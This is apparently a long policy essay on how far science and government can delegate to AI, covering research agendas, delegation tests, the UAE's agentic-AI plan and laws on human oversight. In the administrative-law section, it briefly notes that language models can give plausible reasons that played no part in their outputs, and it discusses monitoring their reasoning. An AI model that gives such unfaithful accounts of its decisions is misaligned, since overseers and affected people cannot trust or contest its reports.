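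Ratti nevertheless thinks Humphreys exaggerated the loss, partly because opacity is a problem for only some scientific goals. Biologists who want to explain a cancer need to know how its parts act on each other, and the best-performing models are too large and complex to show this. But biologists who only want to sort tumours into types can check the model's classes against clinical and laboratory measurements, and a model that no one can interpret may pass this check.

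Humphreys also focused on the inside of the network, but people make many of the choices around it. They define the problem, prepare the data and decide what counts as good performance. For example, they have to judge whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm, and whether to include patchy records from an underserved area, which would make the data more representative but lower their quality. Scientists can set standards for these choices and monitor how well a system meets them.

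This reply is convincing for a model that a team builds for a particular purpose, but less so for agentic AI. Ratti notes that software increasingly constructs the features that experts used to choose by hand. A system that carries out a whole project could also select the data, the measure of success and the checks. People could still make these choices, but they wouldn't have to. Hosseini would avoid this problem by having people do the research and AI check it.

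Outsiders have even less control than the researchers who run a system. Noble (2026), in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, points out that peer reviewers cannot verify AI models by reproducing them, so they have to trust the authors' descriptions. She also thinks opacity makes it easier for researchers to accept a wrong conclusion, especially one that supports their hypothesis.

Ratti concedes that machine learning also influences scientists' aims. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to explain mechanisms, but the new tools are better at prediction and classification, so biologists who use them tend to prioritize those goals. Weaker control of methods can therefore lead to a loss of direction, since a field could give up on explanation without anyone deciding that it matters less.

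### Illusions of understanding

Scientists who lose understanding may not notice. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, studied what researchers hope AI will do for them and found four imagined roles. An "Oracle" would digest the literature and suggest hypotheses, and a "Surrogate" would generate data, for example by simulating human participants. A "Quant" would analyse data too large or complex for people, while an "Arbiter" would judge papers and predict which findings will replicate. All four promise to make science more productive and more objective, which makes AI tools easy to trust. Messeri and Crockett warn that this trust can produce three illusions:

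- **Explanatory depth:** a researcher believes she understands something more deeply than she does. Her model may predict a phenomenon with 97% accuracy, and she may mistake this for being able to explain it.
- **Exploratory breadth:** scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools are good at testing.
- **Objectivity:** scientists believe that a tool has no standpoint, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

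Much of the evidence for these illusions comes from people who are not scientists. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although they had no basis for this. Other studies found that people overestimate their knowledge after searching the internet for explanations, and that students do the same after using AI to answer test questions. Explanations of AI systems can have a similar effect. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which participants felt they understood a system after receiving explanations of it but predicted its decisions poorly.

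Messeri and Crockett accept some uses of AI in science and recognize that some of these illusions are older than AI. They think the risk may be low when a researcher uses AI for something she could do herself, such as writing code in a language she knows. But even competent users could contribute to a "monoculture", in which methods and questions suited to AI crowd out others because they produce papers faster.

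Research since 2024 gives this account some support. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who had AI help while learning a new programming library later understood its concepts less well, were worse at debugging, and had saved little time. That is evidence of lost understanding, though not necessarily of an illusion of understanding. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes how overconfidence could build up in a conversation with AI. A researcher offers a tentative premise, the AI elaborates on it, and she uses the elaboration in her next prompt as if it were established. So far, the evidence for such loops comes from social rather than scientific settings.

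In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), working scientists wrote a climate assessment with an AI assistant and contributed most of the final text themselves. When asked afterwards whether the assistant's draft had anchored their thinking, 31% agreed, 23% disagreed and 46% were neutral. None fully trusted it. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 13 people, and a survey is a poor way to detect an illusion because people who have one don't know it.

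Some researchers already take precautions. AI wrote all but one section of *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a paper on a method for training neural networks. In the remaining section, the human authors warn that AI can make a project appear more settled than it is. They say they inspected the theorems, proofs and experimental logs by hand and told the AI to weaken or remove unsupported claims. None of this work measures how often scientists mistake an AI's output for their own understanding, so the illusions remain a plausible risk of unknown size.

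### Has AI narrowed what scientists study?

The evidence about breadth is better. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. A later version, which *Nature* accepted, covers papers from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. Its F1-score, which penalises both missed papers and false alarms, was 0.875 out of 1 against experts' labels. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

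To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues placed the papers in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then sampled AI papers and other papers and compared the diameter of the region each sample covered.

| Measure | AI research compared with other research |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist each year | About 3 times as many |
| Citations per scientist each year | Nearly 5 times as many |
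| Time until a junior scientist leads a project | 1.37 years shorter |
| Range of topics covered | 4.63% smaller |
| How often papers citing the same work also cite each other | 22% less |

The narrowing appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. An AI paper and the papers citing it covered slightly more ground than their non-AI counterparts, so narrower follow-up work does not explain the narrowing. But AI research as a whole clustered around popular problems, where scientists worked in what Hao and colleagues call "lonely crowds", paying less attention to each other and sometimes duplicating work. The main cause seems to be data availability. Funding priorities and a topic's prior impact had almost no relationship with where scientists adopted AI.

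These results fit the illusion of exploratory breadth. Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics that scientists study, but their 4.63% figure is the gap in range between AI papers and other papers. It does not show that the range has narrowed by 4.63% across science as a whole, and AI papers make up less than 1% of the total. The gap would matter more if most research came to resemble today's AI research.

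The career advantages may partly reflect which scientists adopt AI. They persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but the researchers say they cannot fully establish causation. Their method also misses AI use that scientists do not mention in their papers, and the study leaves out the social sciences. Most of the evidence comes from older forms of machine learning, and the results for generative AI are only preliminary. The researchers also point out that concentration is not always harmful, because overlapping work can help scientists replicate findings and reach practical solutions sooner.

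### Who should choose the questions?

How much a narrower agenda matters depends on what it leaves out, and scientific facts alone can't show which omissions are serious. Philip Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) addresses this problem. As Heidari and Mohseni present his view, the significance of a research question depends on human interests, and the people affected should decide it by deliberating together. On this view, patients with back pain should have a say in whether researchers study operations, exercise or the working conditions that injure people's backs, but not in whether an operation works.

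One objection is that a sufficiently good AI could work out what people value, and might even represent them better than the present system, in which scientists and funders choose most questions with little input from anyone else. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that aggregates preferences and proposes research agendas, but they compare letting it decide to cancelling an election because a computer can predict the winner. An election result has authority because citizens deliberated and voted, and deliberation also helps form the values the computer would be predicting. A patient who wants more drug trials, for example, may change her mind after listening to a nurse who treats workplace injuries.

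The analogy fits large decisions, such as how to divide a health research budget, better than small ones. Nobody holds an election to decide which drug candidate to test first. Heidari and Mohseni accept this and would let AI make many routine choices, provided that people set the standards and can reject its proposals. They answer the complaint about present practice by calling for more inclusive deliberation. That is reasonable, but the complaint also implies that handing the agenda to AI would often take more power from funders and senior scientists than from the public.

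Even people who formally choose the research agenda depend on their tools. Krenn and Champion expect humans to keep setting science's broad directions, but they warn that hidden biases in the design of AI systems may leave whole areas unexplored. If most laboratories bought their systems from the same few companies, those companies' design choices would make some questions easier to pursue than others. Heidari and Mohseni therefore favour open or publicly governed models for science.

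### A test for delegating research

In their October 2026 framework, Heidari and Mohseni assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so that better models will not make their conclusions obsolete. They argue that even then, "durable, collective human understanding" would be an indispensable aim of science. Understanding is collective if the members of a scientific community can together explain and challenge the community's knowledge claims, even though no individual grasps everything. It is durable if they pass this ability on to new researchers.

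Their test for delegating a task has two parts. The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so. Accountable people must also decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends. Applied to the stages of research, the test gives these default rules:

| Stage | What AI may do | What researchers keep |
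|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Suggest questions and hypotheses | A named person chooses and gives reasons |
| Choosing methods | Propose and criticise methods | They adopt only methods they understand |
| Investigation | Routine work, such as finding papers for a review | Work that itself produces understanding, such as an ethnographer's contact with participants |
| Validation | Check proofs, code and quotations extensively | Understanding of the work and of any correction that changes a result |
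| Interpretation | Offer alternative readings | The final judgement |
| Writing | Elaborate and polish an argument | Working out the argument and defending every claim |
| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references | A named reviewer judges the central argument |

Trainees would do the skill-building parts of each stage themselves until they were competent. No one can observe whether an experienced researcher had an idea before asking an AI, so Heidari and Mohseni would test whether she can defend her work without AI in talks, examinations and replies to reviewers.

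Their own paper shows how much AI involvement this permits. They disclose that the wording of both their central definition and the two-part test began as suggestions from Claude, an AI model, which also drafted several sections from points they supplied. By their standard, this is acceptable if they can defend every claim. A critic might reply that people can learn to defend ideas they would never have chosen. The framework addresses this by requiring that a named researcher be genuinely able to reject what the AI proposes, but outsiders will find that ability harder to check than her grasp of the argument.

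### The case for relying on what nobody understands

Scientists already depend on much that they cannot check. Few physicists can derive the results behind their instruments, and biologists trust statisticians whose proofs they could not follow. Modern research would stop if scientists had to understand everything they used. The philosopher Ortmann argues that relying on AI requires only that someone has established its reliability.

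Heidari and Mohseni reply that when a biologist trusts a statistician, someone still understands the statistics, and colleagues can question that person and hold them responsible. When researchers stopped doing calculations by hand, toolmakers and specialists still understood them. AI can take over a task without anyone still understanding it. The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, is an intermediate example. In 1977 Appel and Haken published a proof in which a computer had checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians disputed whether this counted as a proof, and came to accept it partly because people had devised the strategy and understood the program. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model, many with proofs that software can check. Software can confirm that a result follows even if nobody knows why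 it does.

This distinguishes AI from a trusted colleague, but an unexplained result may still be fit for use. We want colleagues who can answer questions partly because questions expose mistakes, and sometimes an experiment exposes them better.

Another objection is that AI systems which explain and criticise claims could count as members of the scientific community, so what they understand would be part of what the community understands. Heidari and Mohseni answer that science serves human ends only when humans hold the understanding. Someone who rejects that principle will think this answer assumes what it is meant to prove. Their practical argument is stronger. People need enough understanding to check an AI system themselves as long as nobody can confirm its reliability and aims without relying on AI. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this argument would be weaker if researchers could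 verify that AI was aligned with human values.

The most serious objection to insisting on human-led research is that it could delay treatments that save lives. In *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) ask whether people would accept a cure for cancer that no one could explain but that had passed animal and human testing. A dying patient would have good reason to accept it. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully knowing how they worked, and they still prescribe lithium without that knowledge. If insisting on human-led research delayed such a cure by five years, patients it could have saved would die so that others could understand the science.

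Heidari and Mohseni distinguish *verified* findings, whose correctness scientists have checked by accepted methods, from *understood* findings, which members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. They would let people use a verified finding, such as a cure, while researchers try to explain it. Researchers would state in their papers whether anyone understands an AI-found result and whether their own arguments rely on a result that no one understands. Funders would pay for efforts to explain findings, starting with those whose failure would be seriously harmful or hard to reverse. Heidari and Mohseni admit that this money could have gone towards finding new cures.

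They also allow research to skip the work of understanding in an emergency. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must agree through a democratic process, and the researchers must disclose what they skipped and prioritize it later. People would still decide the aims. But a democratic process may be too slow in a fast-moving epidemic, so a parliament would probably need to decide beforehand what counts as an emergency and who may declare one.

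### When is reliability enough for a public decision?

A medicines regulator is well placed to act on an unexplained AI finding because, as Lazar pointed out, researchers can test treatments in randomised trials. The trials need not rely on the AI that found the drug, and the regulator can withdraw the drug if harm appears later. An explanation would still help doctors predict how the drug might affect people left out of the trials, such as pregnant women or patients taking several other medicines.

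A pollution limit is a harder case. Suppose an AI model predicts that halving the limit for an industrial chemical would prevent 400 deaths a year. The government cannot randomly assign people to breathe the chemical for thirty years, so it has to rely on the model's record with other chemicals, which may be a poor guide to this one. Factory owners and local residents will both want to challenge the figure, but if the prediction comes without reasons, they can only dispute the model's general reliability. Before acting on the prediction, the government should at least have independent evidence for it, or experts who can explain how the chemical causes harm. The government must also decide how much evidence is enough when a mistake in either direction would be harmful, which is partly a value judgement that an accurate model cannot settle.

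Except in a genuine emergency, an irreversible decision needs more than a good predictive record to support it. A government considering whether to release an engineered organism into the wild, for example, may have no comparable cases from which to judge a prediction of the effects, and may be unable to undo the release if the prediction is wrong.

An individual decision can be explained even when it relies on a finding that nobody can explain. An insurer could tell a patient that it refused to pay for her back operation because, in trials on people with her condition, surgery did no better than physiotherapy. Even if nobody knows the biological reason, she can ask to see the trials, argue that her condition differs from that of the people in them, and appeal.

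Dependence can also build up across many decisions that were each reasonable. *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, by Zenil, Tegner and colleagues, predicts that scientists may soon rely on AI strategies they do not fully understand, because they trust the practical results. A ministry that bases dozens of rules on such results may not know which rules to revisit when one result fails. Heidari and Mohseni suggest treating the gap between verified and understood findings as one indicator of a field's dependence on AI, and letting each field decide how large a gap to accept. Where public rules rest on the findings, legislators and the people bound by those rules also have a claim to take part in that decision.

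## Choosing which decisions to delegate and which to keep

Everyday public decisions, such as new drug approvals, differ in whether an agency can test them beforehand and undo them afterwards. An agency can use these differences to work out how much of each decision to hand to software.

### Weizenbaum's reserved decisions

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an early and influential case for leaving some decisions to people. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed that some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can.

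Weizenbaum objected most strongly to replacing people in roles that depend on respect, understanding and love between people. He accepted that computers could produce judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but he thought nobody should delegate these tasks to them, because a machine that does not share human life will always be alien to human concerns. He was also wary of uses whose side effects are irreversible and hard to foresee.

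Better computers do not refute this argument, because it concerns the relationship between people and those who judge them. But it gives little help with ordinary administration, where one claimant may want a sympathetic caseworker and another may prefer to get her money quickly without talking to anyone. Weizenbaum's worry about irreversible effects is easier to turn into a test.

### Six questions

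An agency should first break a decision into steps, because software might safely execute one step and only advise on another. Refusing a back operation, for example, involves setting the rule on coverage, finding the patient's records and applying the rule to them. The agency can then ask about each step:

1. Does it settle a conflict of values or apply a settled rule?
2. Can the agency measure errors?
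3. Can the agency reverse the harm if it makes a mistake?
4. Does the step use force or remove a basic right?
5. Can the affected person contest the result?
6. Can the government withdraw the delegation?

Software may apply a rule faster and more consistently than officials do once a legislature has settled it. But if people still disagree about what the rule should be, there is no correct answer for software to find, and those who must live with the result are entitled to argue about it. Some value choices look technical. When a model ranks applicants for public housing, its weights determine how much one family's overcrowding counts against another's unsafe stairs, and a neutral-looking score can hide that choice. Officials should look for weights, thresholds and targets before they conclude that a step only applies a rule. AI can help by showing how the ranking would change under different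 weights.

An agency has a stronger case for delegating a decision when it can measure errors, because it can then check whether the software does better than its staff and notice if it gets worse. It cannot make these checks when nobody can observe the right answer. This is not a decisive reason to keep the decision with officials, because their errors are then hard to measure too. But one program can repeat a mistake in every case, as Australia's Robodebt system did.

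Software can safely do more when the agency can undo its mistakes. An office can reissue a wrongly refused parking permit the next day, but paying a benefit a year late does not give a family back the home it lost while waiting. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, two former digital policy officials, describe how Arkansas and Idaho used algorithms instead of nurses to assess home care needs. Some severely disabled people lost 20–50% of their care overnight. Courts eventually stopped the systems, but by then some patients had suffered preventable complications. Slow human decisions also cause harm that money cannot fully repair, so an agency short of caseworkers might let software approve clear claims at once while people decide every refusal. The agency would have to accept some wrongful approvals, since demanding the money back later can be as harsh as refusing it.

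A person should make decisions about force and basic rights even when software is accurate, because someone must answer to a prisoner for detaining him, and because officials can refuse an unlawful order. Officials also abuse force, though, and a good model might lead courts to detain fewer harmless people. This is a reason to let judges see the model's recommendation before they decide.

Delegating a decision is safer when people can appeal to someone who can change the result before the damage is done. Software can help by immediately giving each person the reasons for a decision in their own language. But appeals correct only the mistakes that people notice and have time to contest. They also do not help with decisions that affect everyone a little, such as a cut in street cleaning.

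Staying able to take a decision back from an AI system costs money, because the agency must keep trained staff, usable records and a contract that lets it leave the vendor. A government might reasonably spend less on this for parking permits than for pensions. If it can't afford to do this at all, some of the savings that justified the delegation aren't real.

The answers determine whether the software should only advise or also decide and execute. If a step settles a conflict of values or removes a basic right, software should at most recommend. For other steps, the agency can let software decide and execute only if the agency can measure errors, reverse harm and hear appeals in time. Otherwise, the software should only recommend. If the agency could not withdraw the software, it should postpone the delegation until it can.

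### What administrative law adds

Legislatures have long delegated power to agencies that know more than their overseers and whose aims may drift from the purpose they were created for. AI systems pose the same two problems. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from how US law handles delegation to agencies. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, for example to set the level of risk at which a company must evaluate its system thoroughly, but most of its lessons apply to other public decisions.

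US law controls delegation partly by limiting the grant of power. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit to delegate a question of major importance. Telling an AI system to "manage housing applications well" would fail such a standard, while an instruction that listed the criteria and said which cases to refer to an officer might pass. Caputo also suggests ruling out delegation in some areas, or at least requiring substantial human instruction and oversight in them.

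Judges often cannot tell whether a technical decision is right, but they can check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons rather than a justification it made up later. Caputo would ask AI systems for reasons too. The analogy between agencies and AI systems is weakest here, because a language model can write plausible reasons that played no part in producing its output. Caputo hopes that techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning will eventually give people more insight into AI systems than they have into human officials. Until then, a reviewer should compare the decision with the evidence in the file and treat the model's explanation as unverified.

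Agencies making rules must also notify the public and consider its comments, partly because the people affected know things the experts do not. Caputo would likewise require AI systems to consider human input and respond to it.

Delegation can also end. In 1984 the Supreme Court adopted a doctrine under which judges deferred to agencies' readings of the statutes they administered. It abandoned the doctrine forty years later because, according to Caputo, it gave agencies too much autonomy with too little oversight. A legislature could reconsider delegations to software sooner by giving each one an expiry date, so that continuing it would require a new decision.

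These devices still allow a good deal of delegation. In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system allocates a company's limited safety testers across different risks. It must explain its choices, and a person must approve very large shifts. In another, AI does much of the research behind a risk threshold, but an accountable person accepts or rejects the figure it proposes.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues for much wider use of AI in government. It describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which governments need expertise to deal with complex problems but become harder to oversee as they acquire it. Procedural safeguards have accumulated until they too make government hard to follow. US regulators took three years to change one number, the limit for fine-particle air pollution, and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble to do it.

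AI could make such decisions easier to understand. Agencies could use it to process comments, and courts, legislators and the public could use it to search the record and find the assumptions behind a conclusion. This would change some answers to the six questions, since a resident who cannot read a 10,000-page file might be able to contest the decision with AI's help. But any summary of that file requires choices about what matters. If it presents a contested trade-off between health and jobs as a technical finding, the decision looks neutral and the resident has less to argue about.

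Caputo proposes a dossier for each system an agency uses, recording its purpose, versions, evaluation and monitoring. He would also require new procedure when a change to a model amounts to amending the rule it applies. This would catch value choices made through an update. If a new version of an insurer's model began refusing operations to patients the old version would have approved, the agency could not treat the update as routine maintenance.

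The question about withdrawal is urgent because, according to Caputo's figures, US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government was reducing its expert workforce.

### Should everyone have a right to a human decision?

A simpler policy would be to give everyone a right to have a person decide. European law already limits solely automated decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers several justifications for a general right and rejects them all. Accuracy does not justify it, because machines are sometimes more accurate than people. Nor does people's interest in taking part and being given reasons, since many human procedures offer little of either and an automated one can be designed to offer more. The objection that machines treat people as members of a category applies to officials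 too. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", to protect due process, privacy and equality.

Huq's objections to a general right to a human decision are persuasive. A shopkeeper renewing a licence gains little from having a clerk make the decision, and she may wait longer. The clerk's time would be better spent on a claimant whose circumstances the rules did not anticipate. But calibration cannot settle a conflict of values, because there is no correct answer to calibrate against. It also does not satisfy a parent's claim that somebody should hear her and answer to her before the state takes her child. This supports a narrower right to a human decision where basic rights are at stake, with access to a human reviewer in other cases.

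### Canada's graded duties

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which its Treasury Board issued in 2019, turns similar questions into duties that grow with the stakes. Before using a system, a federal department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system on one of four levels, according to its likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests and on ecosystems. The original directive set these duties, among others:

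| Level | Expected effects | Who may make the final decision | Explanation owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system | A general account of common results |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system | Reasons on request after a refusal |
| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person | Reasons with every refusal |
| IV | Very high; permanent and irreversible | A person | Reasons with every refusal |

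Grading the duties focuses officials' attention where mistakes would do the most harm. However, a department that wants to use a system has an incentive to score it leniently, and several reassuring answers can offset an alarming one in the total. A fixed limit therefore works better than points for decisions that involve force or basic rights.

States have publicly reserved a few decisions entirely for humans. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A mistaken launch would be irreversible, and its victims could not appeal. Commitments on other weapons are looser. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike.

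### Three cases

The six questions give very different answers for renewing a shop's trade licence, removing a child from a family and setting a national budget:

| Question | Trade licence | Child removal | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values or a settled rule? | Settled rule | A legal test that requires judgement | Conflict of values |
| Measurable errors? | Yes, by checking a sample | Only in part | No agreed standard |
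| Reversible harm? | Usually, within days | Often not | Partly, in a later budget |
| Force or a basic right? | Rarely | Yes | Not directly |
| Contestable? | Yes, by appeal | Yes, in court, though perhaps after the removal | Through politics |
| Withdrawable? | Yes, if some clerks remain | Yes, if social workers keep their skills | Yes, if officials can still prepare one |

Software can renew a shop's licence and issue the document without a person's approval. The office should send proposed refusals to an official, because losing the licence could close the shop.

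Software can search a family's records and flag repeated injuries for a social worker, but people should decide whether to remove a child from her home, and a court should be able to review their decision. If they remove her, nobody learns whether she would have been safe at home. Leaving her there can also cause irreversible harm, so the software should not treat doing nothing as the safe option.

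Delegating decisions about benefits can also contribute to family separation, even when the delegation doesn't cover custody. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe a Dutch scandal in which self-learning software falsely flagged about 35,000 families for childcare benefit fraud. The software treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as risk factors. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros they did not owe, some lost their homes, and the state took more than 2,000 children into care. An office deciding whether to delegate would have missed the worst harm if it had asked only whether it could refund a wrongly reclaimed benefit.

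For the budget, AI can forecast revenue, check the arithmetic and show which households would lose from a proposal. The legislature should choose between hospitals, schools and lower taxes. Its members should also be able to request options that the software did not offer, since whoever lists the options can determine much of the outcome. After they pass the budget, software could distribute school funding under a formula they have approved.

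### The UAE's plan for half of government

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of federal government sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will assess ministers and public bodies partly on how quickly they adopt the new standards, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

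In May the Cabinet approved a list of services to convert first and told each ministry to form a team under its minister, as Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* reports. The Cabinet also approved training for 80,000 federal employees. A full strategy followed in November, with targets that include cutting the time government operations take by at least half, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will run their agents, and reviewed plans for Mira, an assistant due to open in March 2027 to everyone who uses government services.

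The agents the federal government has launched do more modest work. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes four: one helps purchasing teams, one gives information to customer service staff, one helps check tax data, and one manages IT services and helps technicians. Individual emirates offer clearer cases of autonomous action. According to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), Ajman has used an agent to renew a trade licence, and Dubai's electricity and water authority said it had converted 16 of its 21 services in under 90 days. That survey, from the end of October, does not give the share of federal work converted.

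It is also unclear what would count towards the 50%. The April announcement promised autonomous decisions, but the November strategy refers to "models supported by Agentic AI", which could include a chatbot that helps an official. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, a finance company's chief information officer, said the target was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, especially simple ones in high demand. He thought problems of trust, governance and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

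Officials say people will stay in charge. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* reports that the UAE's project has covered strategy and policy work since August, under the principle "human leads, AI enables". Under a design guide issued the same month, public bodies are to get customers' consent before an agent acts. The minister for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, said in October that every agent must connect to an "Agent Control Tower" and that both people and other agents do audits. He added, in WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026), that anything affecting "human life and livelihood" is a red line.

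Taken literally, that line would exclude a lot. Mira will begin with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). A foreign worker who loses his permit may lose his livelihood. If Mira collects his documents and an official decides, there is no conflict. But if an agent can refuse the permit, the government needs to explain where it draws the line.

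Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan "reckless". They fear that an agent's mistakes will be widespread and hard to trace, and that people will have to prove their innocence to one automated system after another without reaching a human being. Their precedents mostly involve fraud accusations and cuts to care, which are far more dangerous to automate than the licence renewals now running in Ajman. Their criticism of the incentives is stronger, because a minister assessed on rapid adoption has a reason to automate decisions that would stay with people under the six questions.

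Defenders reply that the technology will help officials and that delay is risky. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* quotes Mohammad Al Gergawi, who chairs the project's national committee, as saying that agentic AI "does not replace people, it makes them more capable". Al Olama warned in Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026) that governments that adopt it slowly could face a widening capability gap. Spending less time on paperwork would benefit residents whether or not the UAE came first in any international ranking.

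Much of this disagreement would disappear if the government sorted its services by risk before counting them. ORF Middle East's *Roundtable roundup agentic AI for government services* summarises a discussion whose participants recommended starting with licence renewals, parking and permit applications. They wanted human decisions to remain central in health care, immigration, welfare, security screening and the courts. The six questions lead to a similar division, but would also separate routine permit approvals from refusals. They would limit AI to an advisory role in policy, the area into which the new strategic track is moving it.

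The Cabinet could withdraw an agent that performed badly, but residents have little power to make it do so. The UAE's rulers do not stand for election, its federal assembly is largely advisory, and most residents are foreigners who cannot vote. Letting individuals appeal an agent's decision to an official who can reverse it therefore matters even more there than in a country where voters can replace the government.

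## What the law requires of human oversight

Many laws require a human to take part in automated decisions to protect the people affected, but they differ in what that human must do. An official who clicks "approve" without opening the file may satisfy one law and break another, so anyone setting up a review process needs to know which laws apply and how much involvement they require.

### Three approaches in 41 policies

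*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 documents on human oversight of public algorithms, including statutes, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk-assessment tools, and sorts them by the main principle each one relies on. Green found the documents partly through news stories and academic articles, so his counts describe prominent policies and may not represent laws worldwide.

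Twenty of the documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Kenya's data protection law, for example, prohibits such decisions by default. In courts and child welfare offices, a person usually makes the final decision, so these laws don't cover many of the algorithms that cause the most public anger. An agency that does fall under such a law can try to avoid it by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Many of the laws also let people request human review afterwards, but this helps only those who know about the right and can wait for the result.

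Another fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. Canada's directive is one of them, since it requires a person to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels. Another is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis*, which allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion about each defendant. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a tool that helps its staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and defends it on the grounds that supervisors are free to disagree with it. These policies allow officials to overrule the machine, but do not establish that they ever do so, or that they do so in the right cases.

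The remaining seven documents require human input to be "meaningful". Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if those decisions receive "meaningful human review". None of the seven defines the term precisely. Green finds three recurring elements: the reviewer has the competence and authority to override the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. This standard is better than only requiring a human to be present, but agencies must still guess how much understanding or weighing is enough.

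### Europe's limits on solely automated decisions

The European rule goes back to Article 15 of the 1995 data protection directive, which gave people a right against solely automated decisions. The right covered processing that evaluated them personally, for example their creditworthiness or performance at work. Countries could make exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, provided there were safeguards. Each country had to write the directive into its own law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced it in 2018, applies directly across the EU.

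Article 22 of the GDPR covers any decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects on a person or affects her in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit would qualify, while choosing the order in which a website lists its forms would not. The article allows such decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
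- the person has given explicit consent.

When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Further limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

Public bodies will mostly have to rely on legislation to authorise fully automated decisions. They rarely have a contract with a claimant, and consent means little when she needs the benefit and only the state can grant it. But Article 22 of the GDPR lists human intervention as a minimum safeguard only for decisions based on contract or consent. Where a law authorises the decision, the legislature chooses the safeguards. EU law therefore does not expressly guarantee that someone refused a benefit by a fully automated system can have a person look at her case, although national law may.

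Germany's Administrative Procedure Act permits fully automated administrative decisions only if a law allows them and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council held that an agency may not base an individual decision exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. Both rules protect self-governance more directly than requiring a reviewer does, because the German rule keeps contested judgements with officials and the French rule stops software from changing the law it applies.

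### When a score becomes a decision

Often one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA explained only in general terms how it calculated scores. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

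The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank's decision were the only one that counted, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

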